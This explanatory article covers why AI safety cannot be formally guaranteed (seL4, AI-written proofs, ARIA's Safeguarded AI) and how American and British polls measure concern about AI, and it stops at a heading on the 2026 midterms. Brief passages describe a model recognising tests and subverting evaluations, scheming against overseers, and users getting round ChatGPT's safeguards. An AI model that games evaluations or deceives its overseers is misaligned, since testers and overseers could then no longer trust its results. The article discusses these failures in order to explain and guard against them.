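# Public concern about AI safety and the absence of formal guarantees

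## What would a guarantee of AI safety be, and why is there none?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accidents or systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. Most of the concern is about large learned models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A company makes one by adjusting billions of numbers until the model produces the right outputs on an enormous set of examples. The company then deploys the model to answer questions, write programs and, increasingly, act through other software with little supervision.

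No one can prove that an AI system will behave safely. Yet in polls, many of them American, the public has mostly ranked AI low among the problems it wants government to deal with. Whether public concern lags behind the danger depends on what a guarantee would be and what "concern" means, and people often leave both vague.

### The parts of a proof

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise requirement under stated assumptions. Formal verification means producing such a proof for a program or design, and a computer usually checks each step. The proof relies on a model of the system and its surroundings.

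Suppose a nurse enters a dose of x millilitres into a hospital pump. If x is greater than 10, the pump's program delivers 10; otherwise it delivers x. In the model, x is a whole number and the machine carries out the comparison as written. The requirement is that the delivered dose never exceeds 10. The proof covers the only two possible cases. If x is greater than 10, the pump delivers exactly 10. Otherwise, it delivers x, which is at most 10. The requirement therefore holds for every dose anyone could enter. Testing every dose instead would be impractical, because a whole number stored in 64 bits can take about 18 billion billion values, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years.

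Now suppose the nurse types −5 by mistake. Because −5 is not greater than 10, the program passes it on, and the pump receives an instruction to deliver a negative dose. The proof still holds, but the requirement was too weak to rule this out. Or suppose the real pump stores doses as floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals. That format includes a special value, "not a number", which results from operations like dividing zero by zero. Testing whether this value is greater than 10 always gives false, so the program passes it to the pump even though it is not a dose. Here the model was wrong, because the proof covered whole numbers and the pump used floating-point numbers. A computer checking the proof would find no error in either case, because the logic is valid.

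### What engineers can prove in 2026

The classic large example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C code and a 200,000-line proof that covers 7,500 of them. Design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years. The proof rules out classes of common error, such as a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

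Even this far more careful work has the same two weaknesses as the pump. The original paper, *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The seL4 project also warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover.

Formal verification now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the formal-methods firm Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that programmers use to build other software. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The work took a few weeks, whereas verifying seL4 alone had taken 20 person-years.

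EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 small test programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses such programs to test open-source libraries with random inputs. Claude proved that each program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, a proof checker, confirmed the proofs. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They do not establish that the libraries have no other bugs, and Claude could not complete proofs for some other targets.

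The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look slightly more impressive than it is. seL4's proof shows that the kernel's code matches a full description of what the kernel should do, whereas "does not crash" is a requirement that fits any program and takes one line to state. An image library could decode every photograph incorrectly and still meet it. But proofs do now take less work to produce, even in hard mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process.

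Proofs are becoming easier to produce, but deciding what to prove is not getting easier. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean such different things by the phrase.

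### Why the proofs stop short of a learned model

Proving that a chatbot is harmless is difficult partly because the requirement itself is hard to state mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests, as an example, that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. Formalising this requires mathematical definitions of harm and causation. Theorists have proposed some, but the paper concedes that neither notion is easy to formalise in general. If someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is fatal, the same answer may help a nurse, reassure or alarm a parent, or kill a person in despair, so the text alone does not determine whether the answer is harmful or useful.

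So the proof would need a model of the reader, and of much else. The people who proved that a library does not crash could rely on a description of a processor, which engineers built to a written standard. No such standard exists for people, markets or living cells. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it adds, a prover would lack accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees about the real world.

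The network itself is a different kind of obstacle. A proof like seL4's relies on the design. Each function in the kernel has a purpose that someone wrote down, and the proof moves from one purpose to the next. A network's developer has a complete record of its multiplications and additions and every number in it, but training leaves no record of what each part is for. No line of the calculation corresponds to "refuse to help with a poisoning", so that kind of proof can't be applied to the network.

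*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, adds that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating floating-point numbers as real numbers simplifies the arithmetic but makes the conclusions irrelevant, for much the same reason that the pump failed. What can be proved about a model's output tends to be trivial, such as that the probabilities it assigns to words lie between 0 and 1. If AI can now write proofs of 180 million lines, size may become less of an obstacle, but there would still be no stated requirement to prove.

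Some theorists hold that a guarantee is impossible in principle. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. They show that the three are incompatible under those definitions. The result depends heavily on how strict the definitions are. Hardly anyone expects a doctor or an aircraft computer never to be wrong about anything, and a system could be more capable than people at nearly everything without always matching them.

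An earlier paper, by Alfonseca and colleagues, used computability theory to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI will do no harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to press accounts that took the paper to show that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. The objection is a good one, because results of this kind show that no single procedure can sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe, whereas an engineer needs a proof for only one program and can choose that program with the proof in mind, as with the pump. The obstacles that matter today are more ordinary. Engineers lack a requirement to prove and a model of the world, and the network is opaque.

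### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose addressing those obstacles directly with an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has the same parts as the pump example, on a larger scale. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

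Under this scheme, where the modellers do not know what will happen, the world model should if possible cover more outcomes than can really occur, so that its errors are on the safe side. The guarantee may be a proof that covers all inputs or, failing that, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. This would give the public a role in setting the specification, which is an unusual proposal for a technical paper.

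A proof can sometimes also work without analyzing the inside of the network. For example, an AI might propose how to route power through an electricity grid. Every plan first goes to a checker, which uses a model of the grid to work out whether the plan would keep the grid within its limits. If it would, the plan goes ahead. If not, a simpler backup controller takes over.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* replies that this moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. The talk would rather see that effort go into listing the dangers and examining each directly. Its best example is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove each sequence safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of human genetic material does, so the talk estimates that meeting this requirement would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.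 The talk also argues against building only verified tools in place of general AI, on the grounds that learned systems would outperform them at the things learning does best, and that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop what to do next. It still supports formal verification as one of several approaches.

One reply to the critics is that if AI systems become able to find every weakness in the software around them, they will probably find one in anything that lacks a proof, and the difficulty of proof does not make the alternatives any safer. This is a strong argument for verifying locks, firewalls and operating systems. It is a much weaker argument for verifying chatbots, because there is no specification to verify them against. On the whole, the critics seem right about open-ended conversation but too pessimistic about grids and pumps, whose surroundings engineers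 understand well.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since put £59 million into a programme along the lines of this proposal. Ammann, who now directs the programme, recounts that the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" of this kind. In November 2025 the programme dropped its planned machine-learning work, and the £18 million set aside for it went to verification tools. Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI development now looked likely to supply many of the needed capabilities.

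The programme made its larger retreat in the revised plan of May 2026. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. A gatekeeper is of little use when people can get the same capabilities without going through it. The agency is now giving £22 million to eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware.

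So the most serious attempt at a guarantee began with the behaviour of powerful AI and now concentrates on proving things about the code and designs that AI produces. The speed of the technology and the lack of political agreement forced this change, rather than any theorem.

### What stands in for proof

Without proof, developers make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The form comes from older safety engineering. A typical case for an AI model might claim that the model will not help a novice build a weapon, argue that it lacks the knowledge to do so, and offer test results as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one of several kinds of evidence, which also include expert assessment and tabletop exercises. One safety case can also support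 another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a robot maker that builds on another company's AI, and examines whether it could rely on Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case about scheming, in which an AI covertly works against the people in charge of it. The robot maker must still write its own safety case for the robot.

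Much of the evidence comes from tests, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Red-teaming finds failures, but the results are harder to interpret when it finds none. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day.

How much does a clean record prove? Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5%:

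(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The "95%" in a 95% upper bound comes from that 5%, and is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound.

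Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a model and see no dangerous answer. The 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is then 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day with the model, the test result is compatible with 30,000 dangerous answers a day. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the testers would need three billion conversations without a dangerous answer. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million safe miles let us conclude that a self-driving car probably fails less than once in a million miles. The rule supports a weaker conclusion, with a 95% bound of three failures per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

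All this assumes that use resembles the test. Suppose the model always fails on one odd kind of request, which testers hit once in 100,000 conversations. Their 10,000 trials will then have about a 90% chance of showing no failures. After release, someone discovers this kind of request and posts it, and soon it appears in one conversation in a hundred. The failure rate is now 1%, more than thirty times the bound, though the model has not changed. Conditions on roads and in factories can also change after testing, but few of those places have many people searching for inputs that make a machine fail.

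It also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. Dalrymple and colleagues highlight the possibility that a system could detect features peculiar to the test environment and subvert the evaluation. If a model recognises 99% of trials as tests and behaves well in all of those, only 100 of the 10,000 conversations are informative, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every one, a clean record is certain however many trials are run, so the test gives no bound.

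Engineers can get more out of limited evidence, for example by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a thousand, and their failures are independent, together they miss only one in a million. But that independence has to be demonstrated. Two monitoring models trained on similar data may well miss the same attacks, in which case the second adds little.

### Four meanings of "concern"

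Without a guarantee of AI safety, a range of outcomes remains possible, some of them very bad. That alone does not establish how afraid people should be. People can respond to it in different ways, and using a single word for all of them tends to hide the differences.

*Belief* is thinking that a risk is real. *Worry* is feeling troubled by it. *Priority* is ranking it above other issues, which depends on its salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind and how much it matters compared with issues such as rent or health care. *Demand* is wanting government to act. Pollsters can ask about any of these, and journalists can report any of the answers as "concern about AI".

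Belief, worry, priority and demand don't have to go together. A retired teacher may think it quite possible that AI will one day cause a catastrophe, yet not worry about it, vote on the cost of living, and still tell a pollster that companies should have to test their models before release. Someone whose job is at risk might be deeply troubled by AI but scornful of talk about extinction.

The claim that the public lags also needs a standard of comparison, and the natural one differs for belief, priority and demand. Public belief can lag behind expert judgement, if the experts agree. Priority is relative, so people may give AI safety a low priority simply because other problems are more pressing. Public demand should be compared with what lawmakers have done, and the public may be ahead of them.

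## How worried is the public about AI, and how has that changed?

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and a little under half say they are concerned that it will end the human race. General concern jumped in 2023 and then stayed roughly level, at least until the summer of 2026. Concern about extinction dipped in 2024 and then came back. Polls from September 2026 gave some higher figures, but they used different questions, and changing the wording can shift answers more than three years of news have.

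These figures measure belief and worry. The figures are far lower when people rank AI against other issues.

### The questions that pollsters repeat

Measuring a change in public opinion requires asking similar people the same question at different times. Few pollsters have done this for AI. As Our World in Data's *Data update* points out, most surveys capture opinion at only one point in time.

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% chose "more concerned" in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, up from 37% in 2021. Almost the whole rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the figure went from 38% to 52% soon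 after the release of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who are more excited than concerned has halved, from 18% to 9%.

The flat total since 2023 hides two movements that cancel out. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited, by age:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
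| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, while the figure in the bottom row has barely changed.

In a yearly survey with Bentley University, the polling company Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% thought so in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Two pollsters asking quite different questions have therefore both found that young people have become more negative about AI, while the public's overall view is about the same as in 2023.

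Neither question mentions catastrophe. For that, the best series is from YouGov, a British-based polling firm. It has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will bring the human race to an end. The figures below combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned:

| Date | Respondents | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, first poll | 20,810 | 46% |
| April 2023, second poll | 1,000 | 46% |
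| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The late 2024 figure is from YouGov, as reported by the marketing publication MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) also gives 37% for March 2025, so the low point appears in more than one poll.

The more recent polls each have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of about √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. The fall from 46% to 36% and the recovery from 36% to 45% are both larger than that, but the rise from 43% to 45% could easily be chance. In the latest poll, from YouGov (2026), 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, almost exactly the same split as three years earlier.

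The two YouGov polls of April 2023 also test whether question order matters. The first asked about extinction straight after a question about pausing AI development, which quoted warnings of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that this would frighten people into saying they were concerned. YouGov therefore ran the second poll, which moved the pause question to the end, listed eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI, and let people first say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% said they were concerned.

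### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans about AI in September 2026, after public warnings about AI agents acting outside human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

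Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% from April can't be read as a 28-point rise in concern over six months, because the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will cause the end* of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially threaten* human survival. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, but expects humanity to survive it, can be concerned about the threat without being concerned about the end. The polls also recorded uncertainty very differently. In YouGov's poll, 18% were not sure, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents fell outside its four levels of concern.

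Comparing results from different pollsters can also make concern appear to fall when it hasn't. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans held that view in a May 2026 YouGov poll for *The Economist*. Compared with the 64% from September, that looks like a drop in concern over a summer of alarming news, but the gap is much more likely to come from differences in the pollsters' samples and answer options.

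The evidence is mixed on whether worry rose in the autumn. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and the 53% who said more harm in September was little changed from March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of September 18–21, reports an increase. Both could be right, since people might become more afraid of a disaster without expecting anything different from AI at home or at work. Asking YouGov's extinction question again would settle the matter better than any of the September polls.

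### What "concerned" can mean

Pollsters usually add "very" and "somewhat" together and report the total as the share who are concerned. In the April 2023 poll that put AI alongside other possible causes of human extinction, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. Many people who choose "somewhat concerned" probably don't actively worry about the event, and mean only that they can imagine it and would not like it. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

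The word "concerned" also mixes belief with worry. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will end humanity, finds this appalling, and answers "very concerned". Her brother thinks it quite likely, but only in a distant century, and answers "not very concerned". A pollster who took their answers as a measure of belief would wrongly conclude that she thinks it more likely than he does.

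YouGov's 2026 survey suggests that many people who are concerned about AI are not scared of it. Asked to choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, 54% of people chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and only 23% "scared".

Polls that ask people directly how likely AI is to end humanity also produce varying figures. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In YouGov's second poll of 2023, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Belief may have fallen between the two polls, but "somewhat likely" is also easier to agree to than "likely".

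Naming a specific cause can raise concern. In the second 2023 poll, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race before the poll mentioned any particular danger. Then 66% of the same sample said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. At least 23% therefore expressed concern about nuclear weapons ending the human race after expressing no concern about its end in general. YouGov connects this with the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a general one that includes it. A mushroom cloud is easier to picture than "the end of the human race", and films have made a robot uprising easier to picture too.

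Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% choose this, while 39% say it does more harm and 9% say more good. Quinnipiac reported no such middle category, and found 53% saying more harm and 34% more good. The questions differ in other ways too, since Quinnipiac's is about day-to-day life. Still, citing Quinnipiac instead of Gallup would make the share of people who think AI does more good than harm look nearly four times as large.

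Some changes in wording have only a small effect. YouGov also split its 2023 sample at random into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One group got the bare question, another first read about the technology leaders who had called for a pause, and the third read about both the leaders and their critics. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. People seem to have had a fairly definite reaction to the idea of a pause, more definite than their reaction when someone asks them for a number.

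### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of wording in this field comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, for experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 912 college-educated members of the public.

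They first asked these graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and gave ten other probabilities for comparison. These included the 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance that a person dies from lightning over a lifetime, and the roughly 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. This time the median estimate was 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

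The first answer for the probability of extinction is 750,000 times the second. If the graduates believed the first, they should have been demanding emergency measures. The second would make extinction one-fiftieth as likely as their own death by lightning, so they could reasonably have ignored it.

People do not seem to have held either number as a belief before the researchers asked. They tend to answer percentage questions in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, which is already a serious risk when the outcome is extinction. Someone who means "hardly any chance" may write 1 or 2 without meaning one in a hundred or one in fifty. The "1 in X" format makes it easy to give much smaller odds, and examples such as lightning and the presidency encourage people to do so. The researchers changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so the result does not show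 which had the larger effect. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with the same examples written as percentages, or with more common events in the list.

The ratio between the risk estimates changed much less with the answer format than the estimates did. The graduates' median for AI was two-fifths of their median for extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. They apparently had a view of AI's share of the danger, though no settled view of how large the danger is.

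Percentages alone can also give conflicting impressions of public concern. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes its earlier survey of Americans about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, so a campaigner and a sceptic could both cite the survey accurately. The median was also more than seven times the 2% that the college graduates gave for nearly the same question.

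People's probability judgements have had predictive validity in surveys, despite their biases (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018). Pollsters therefore have good reason to keep asking for the probability of events that people know something about and that researchers can later check, such as whether someone will still be working at 65. Extinction meets neither condition, so a headline that gives the public's "probability of doom" deserves very little weight unless it also includes the question people were asked.

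### Which harms people have in mind

The findings so far come from prompted questions, which name a risk and ask for a reaction to it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) also includes answers in people's own words. In this June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high, and the researchers asked this group for their main reason.

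The most common answer, from 27% of this group, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. One schoolteacher worried that children would hand over their curiosity and problem-solving to a machine and never experience the struggle of real learning. Another 18% mentioned misinformation, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses.

The 17% who mentioned control come to about 10% of all adults. Even that probably overstates how many people had a rogue machine in mind, because the example Pew prints is from a man who thought society would be too slow to regulate the technology. Many more people express concern about control when pollsters raise the subject themselves. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important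 for the government to keep AI under human control.

People also worry less about extinction than about other harms from AI. In its 2026 survey, YouGov listed fifteen possible results of AI and asked each person to rate ten of them. The share who were very concerned was 63% for deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio), 57% for a decline of human oversight in decision-making, 54% for loss of privacy, 45% for job replacement and 44% for the creation of harmful weapons. The lowest share for any of the fifteen was 37%, for the reinforcement of society's biases, which is about twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

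People also seem to fear people misusing AI more than AI itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Jobs are the most personal of these concerns. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Most workers, however, expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who told YouGov they were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI barely changed: 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in the spring of 2026.

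The same gap appears in more general questions. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. Reports that "half the public thinks AI is dangerous" should therefore specify whether they mean dangerous to society or to individuals.

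### Age, party and country

In YouGov's second poll, in 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By the spring of 2026, the figures were 43% for the younger group and 44% for the older. The recent poll included only 283 people under 30 and 209 aged 65 or over, so it could miss a modest difference, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 30 points. Young adults have become less concerned about extinction but, as Pew found, more concerned about AI in daily life. The share of them who told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

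People who used AI or said they knew a great deal about it were more worried than others. In 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, and 36% overall. One possible explanation for the heavier users' concern is that they were younger, at a time when young people were more worried. Still, in June 2025 about half of weekly users expected AI to be good for society. These views seem compatible, since someone can think a technology is powerful enough to be both very useful and very dangerous.

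The partisan gap among Americans depends on the question. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about extinction, and the difference between the two parties was well within the margin of error. The gap was much wider on the pace of development, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans telling AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

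One explanation is that the issue became more partisan during 2026. The Wisconsin researchers, using data from October 2025, had described AI as not a polarised issue, but by September 2026 President Trump, a Republican, was publicly opposing a slowdown. The other explanation is that "too fast" sounds like a call for regulation, on which the parties already differ, while human extinction does not suggest a particular policy. Distinguishing between the two would require answers to the same question from before and after the possible shift. In any case, a majority of Republicans also think that AI is moving too fast.

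These figures are all American and may not hold elsewhere, though British data from the same spring look broadly similar. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 24% of 2,000 people surveyed in the United Kingdom in April agreed that AI is positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. In YouGov's American survey, 31% expected AI to have positive effects on society and 46% expected negative ones. The British also worry less for themselves than for others. While 57% expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, only 38% of workers were worried about their own job.

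In surveys, 41% of the British public said they were afraid of AI, and 23% of Americans said they were scared. This gap is not a good reason to think the British are more frightened, because the two surveys asked different kinds of questions. The British were asked whether they agreed with a statement, and people readily agree with statements put to them. The Americans were picking words from a list, so they could choose "cautious" or "concerned" instead.

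In the British survey, 30% of men thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 18% of women. Agreement was much higher among British university students (43%) than among the public as a whole, and a small majority of male students agreed. The students were also more likely than the public to expect AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, by 34% to 22%.

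## Why do people who fear AI rank it low among political issues?

Hardly any Americans name AI when pollsters ask for the country's most important problem, yet many who don't name it think it could be catastrophic. In the November 2026 midterm elections, only weeks after a run of alarming news about AI, voters still put the economy far ahead.

### The size of the gap

In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, as Jain reports, and 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two.

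By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. About 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. If the two answers were unrelated, 27% of the 6%, or 1.6% of voters, would have given both. Because of rounding, the true overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, so there may be a modest link. But even at 3%, about nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues above AI. Most voters who ranked AI highly apparently have some other harm in mind.

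Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) lists the answers for January to July 2026. The category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", drew 1% in April and under 0.5% in every other month. In July, under 0.5% meant fewer than about six of the 1,200 adults interviewed.

In AP-NORC's October survey of 1,119 adults, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The figures were 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war in Iran.

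### Why the figures run from under 1% to 35%

Much of the difference comes from how many issues people can choose. AP-NORC's five shares add up to 337%, so the average person counted more than three of those issues as important. Gallup's July answers add up to 133%, or about 1.3 issues per person. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) falls between the two, with voters picking the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16 and then the second biggest.

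Health care is a useful comparison, because it is a familiar issue that appears in all three surveys:

| Question | AI | Health care | Leading economic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July: most important problem, in people's own words | under 0.5% | 4% | 11% |
| Puck, July: biggest issue, from a list | 2% | 5% | 29% |
| Puck, July: biggest or second biggest | 4% | 13% | 45% |
| AP-NORC, October: among the most important to their vote | 35% | 69% | 85% |

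Health care also drops from 69% to 4%, but Gallup's figure does not show that Americans are indifferent to it. The same caution applies to the war in Iran. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May, only 2% of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts chose the war as the top priority for Congress, and 1% chose AI.

But AI's share falls more steeply than health care's as the question gets stricter. It is half of health care's share in AP-NORC's survey, less than a third among the top two issues in Puck's, and less than a seventh in Gallup's. Many people agree that AI matters when someone mentions it, but few think of it unprompted.

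Gallup's figure for AI is probably somewhat low because Gallup sorts each answer into a category. Someone who says that AI is taking people's jobs may be counted under unemployment, which drew 1% in July. Still, other polls put AI almost as low. In Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 3% chose AI as the biggest or second-biggest issue, and in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% did, the same as in July. In Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), 29% of registered voters gave an economic answer when asked in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about, and AI was not among the subjects that reached 4%.

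Labow uses the word "prioritise" to describe the eight in ten adults who want the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. The word can mislead, because they could want both without ranking any other issue lower. Their answer measures demand for these policies, which is compatible with AI's low ranking among political issues.

### The November 2026 midterms

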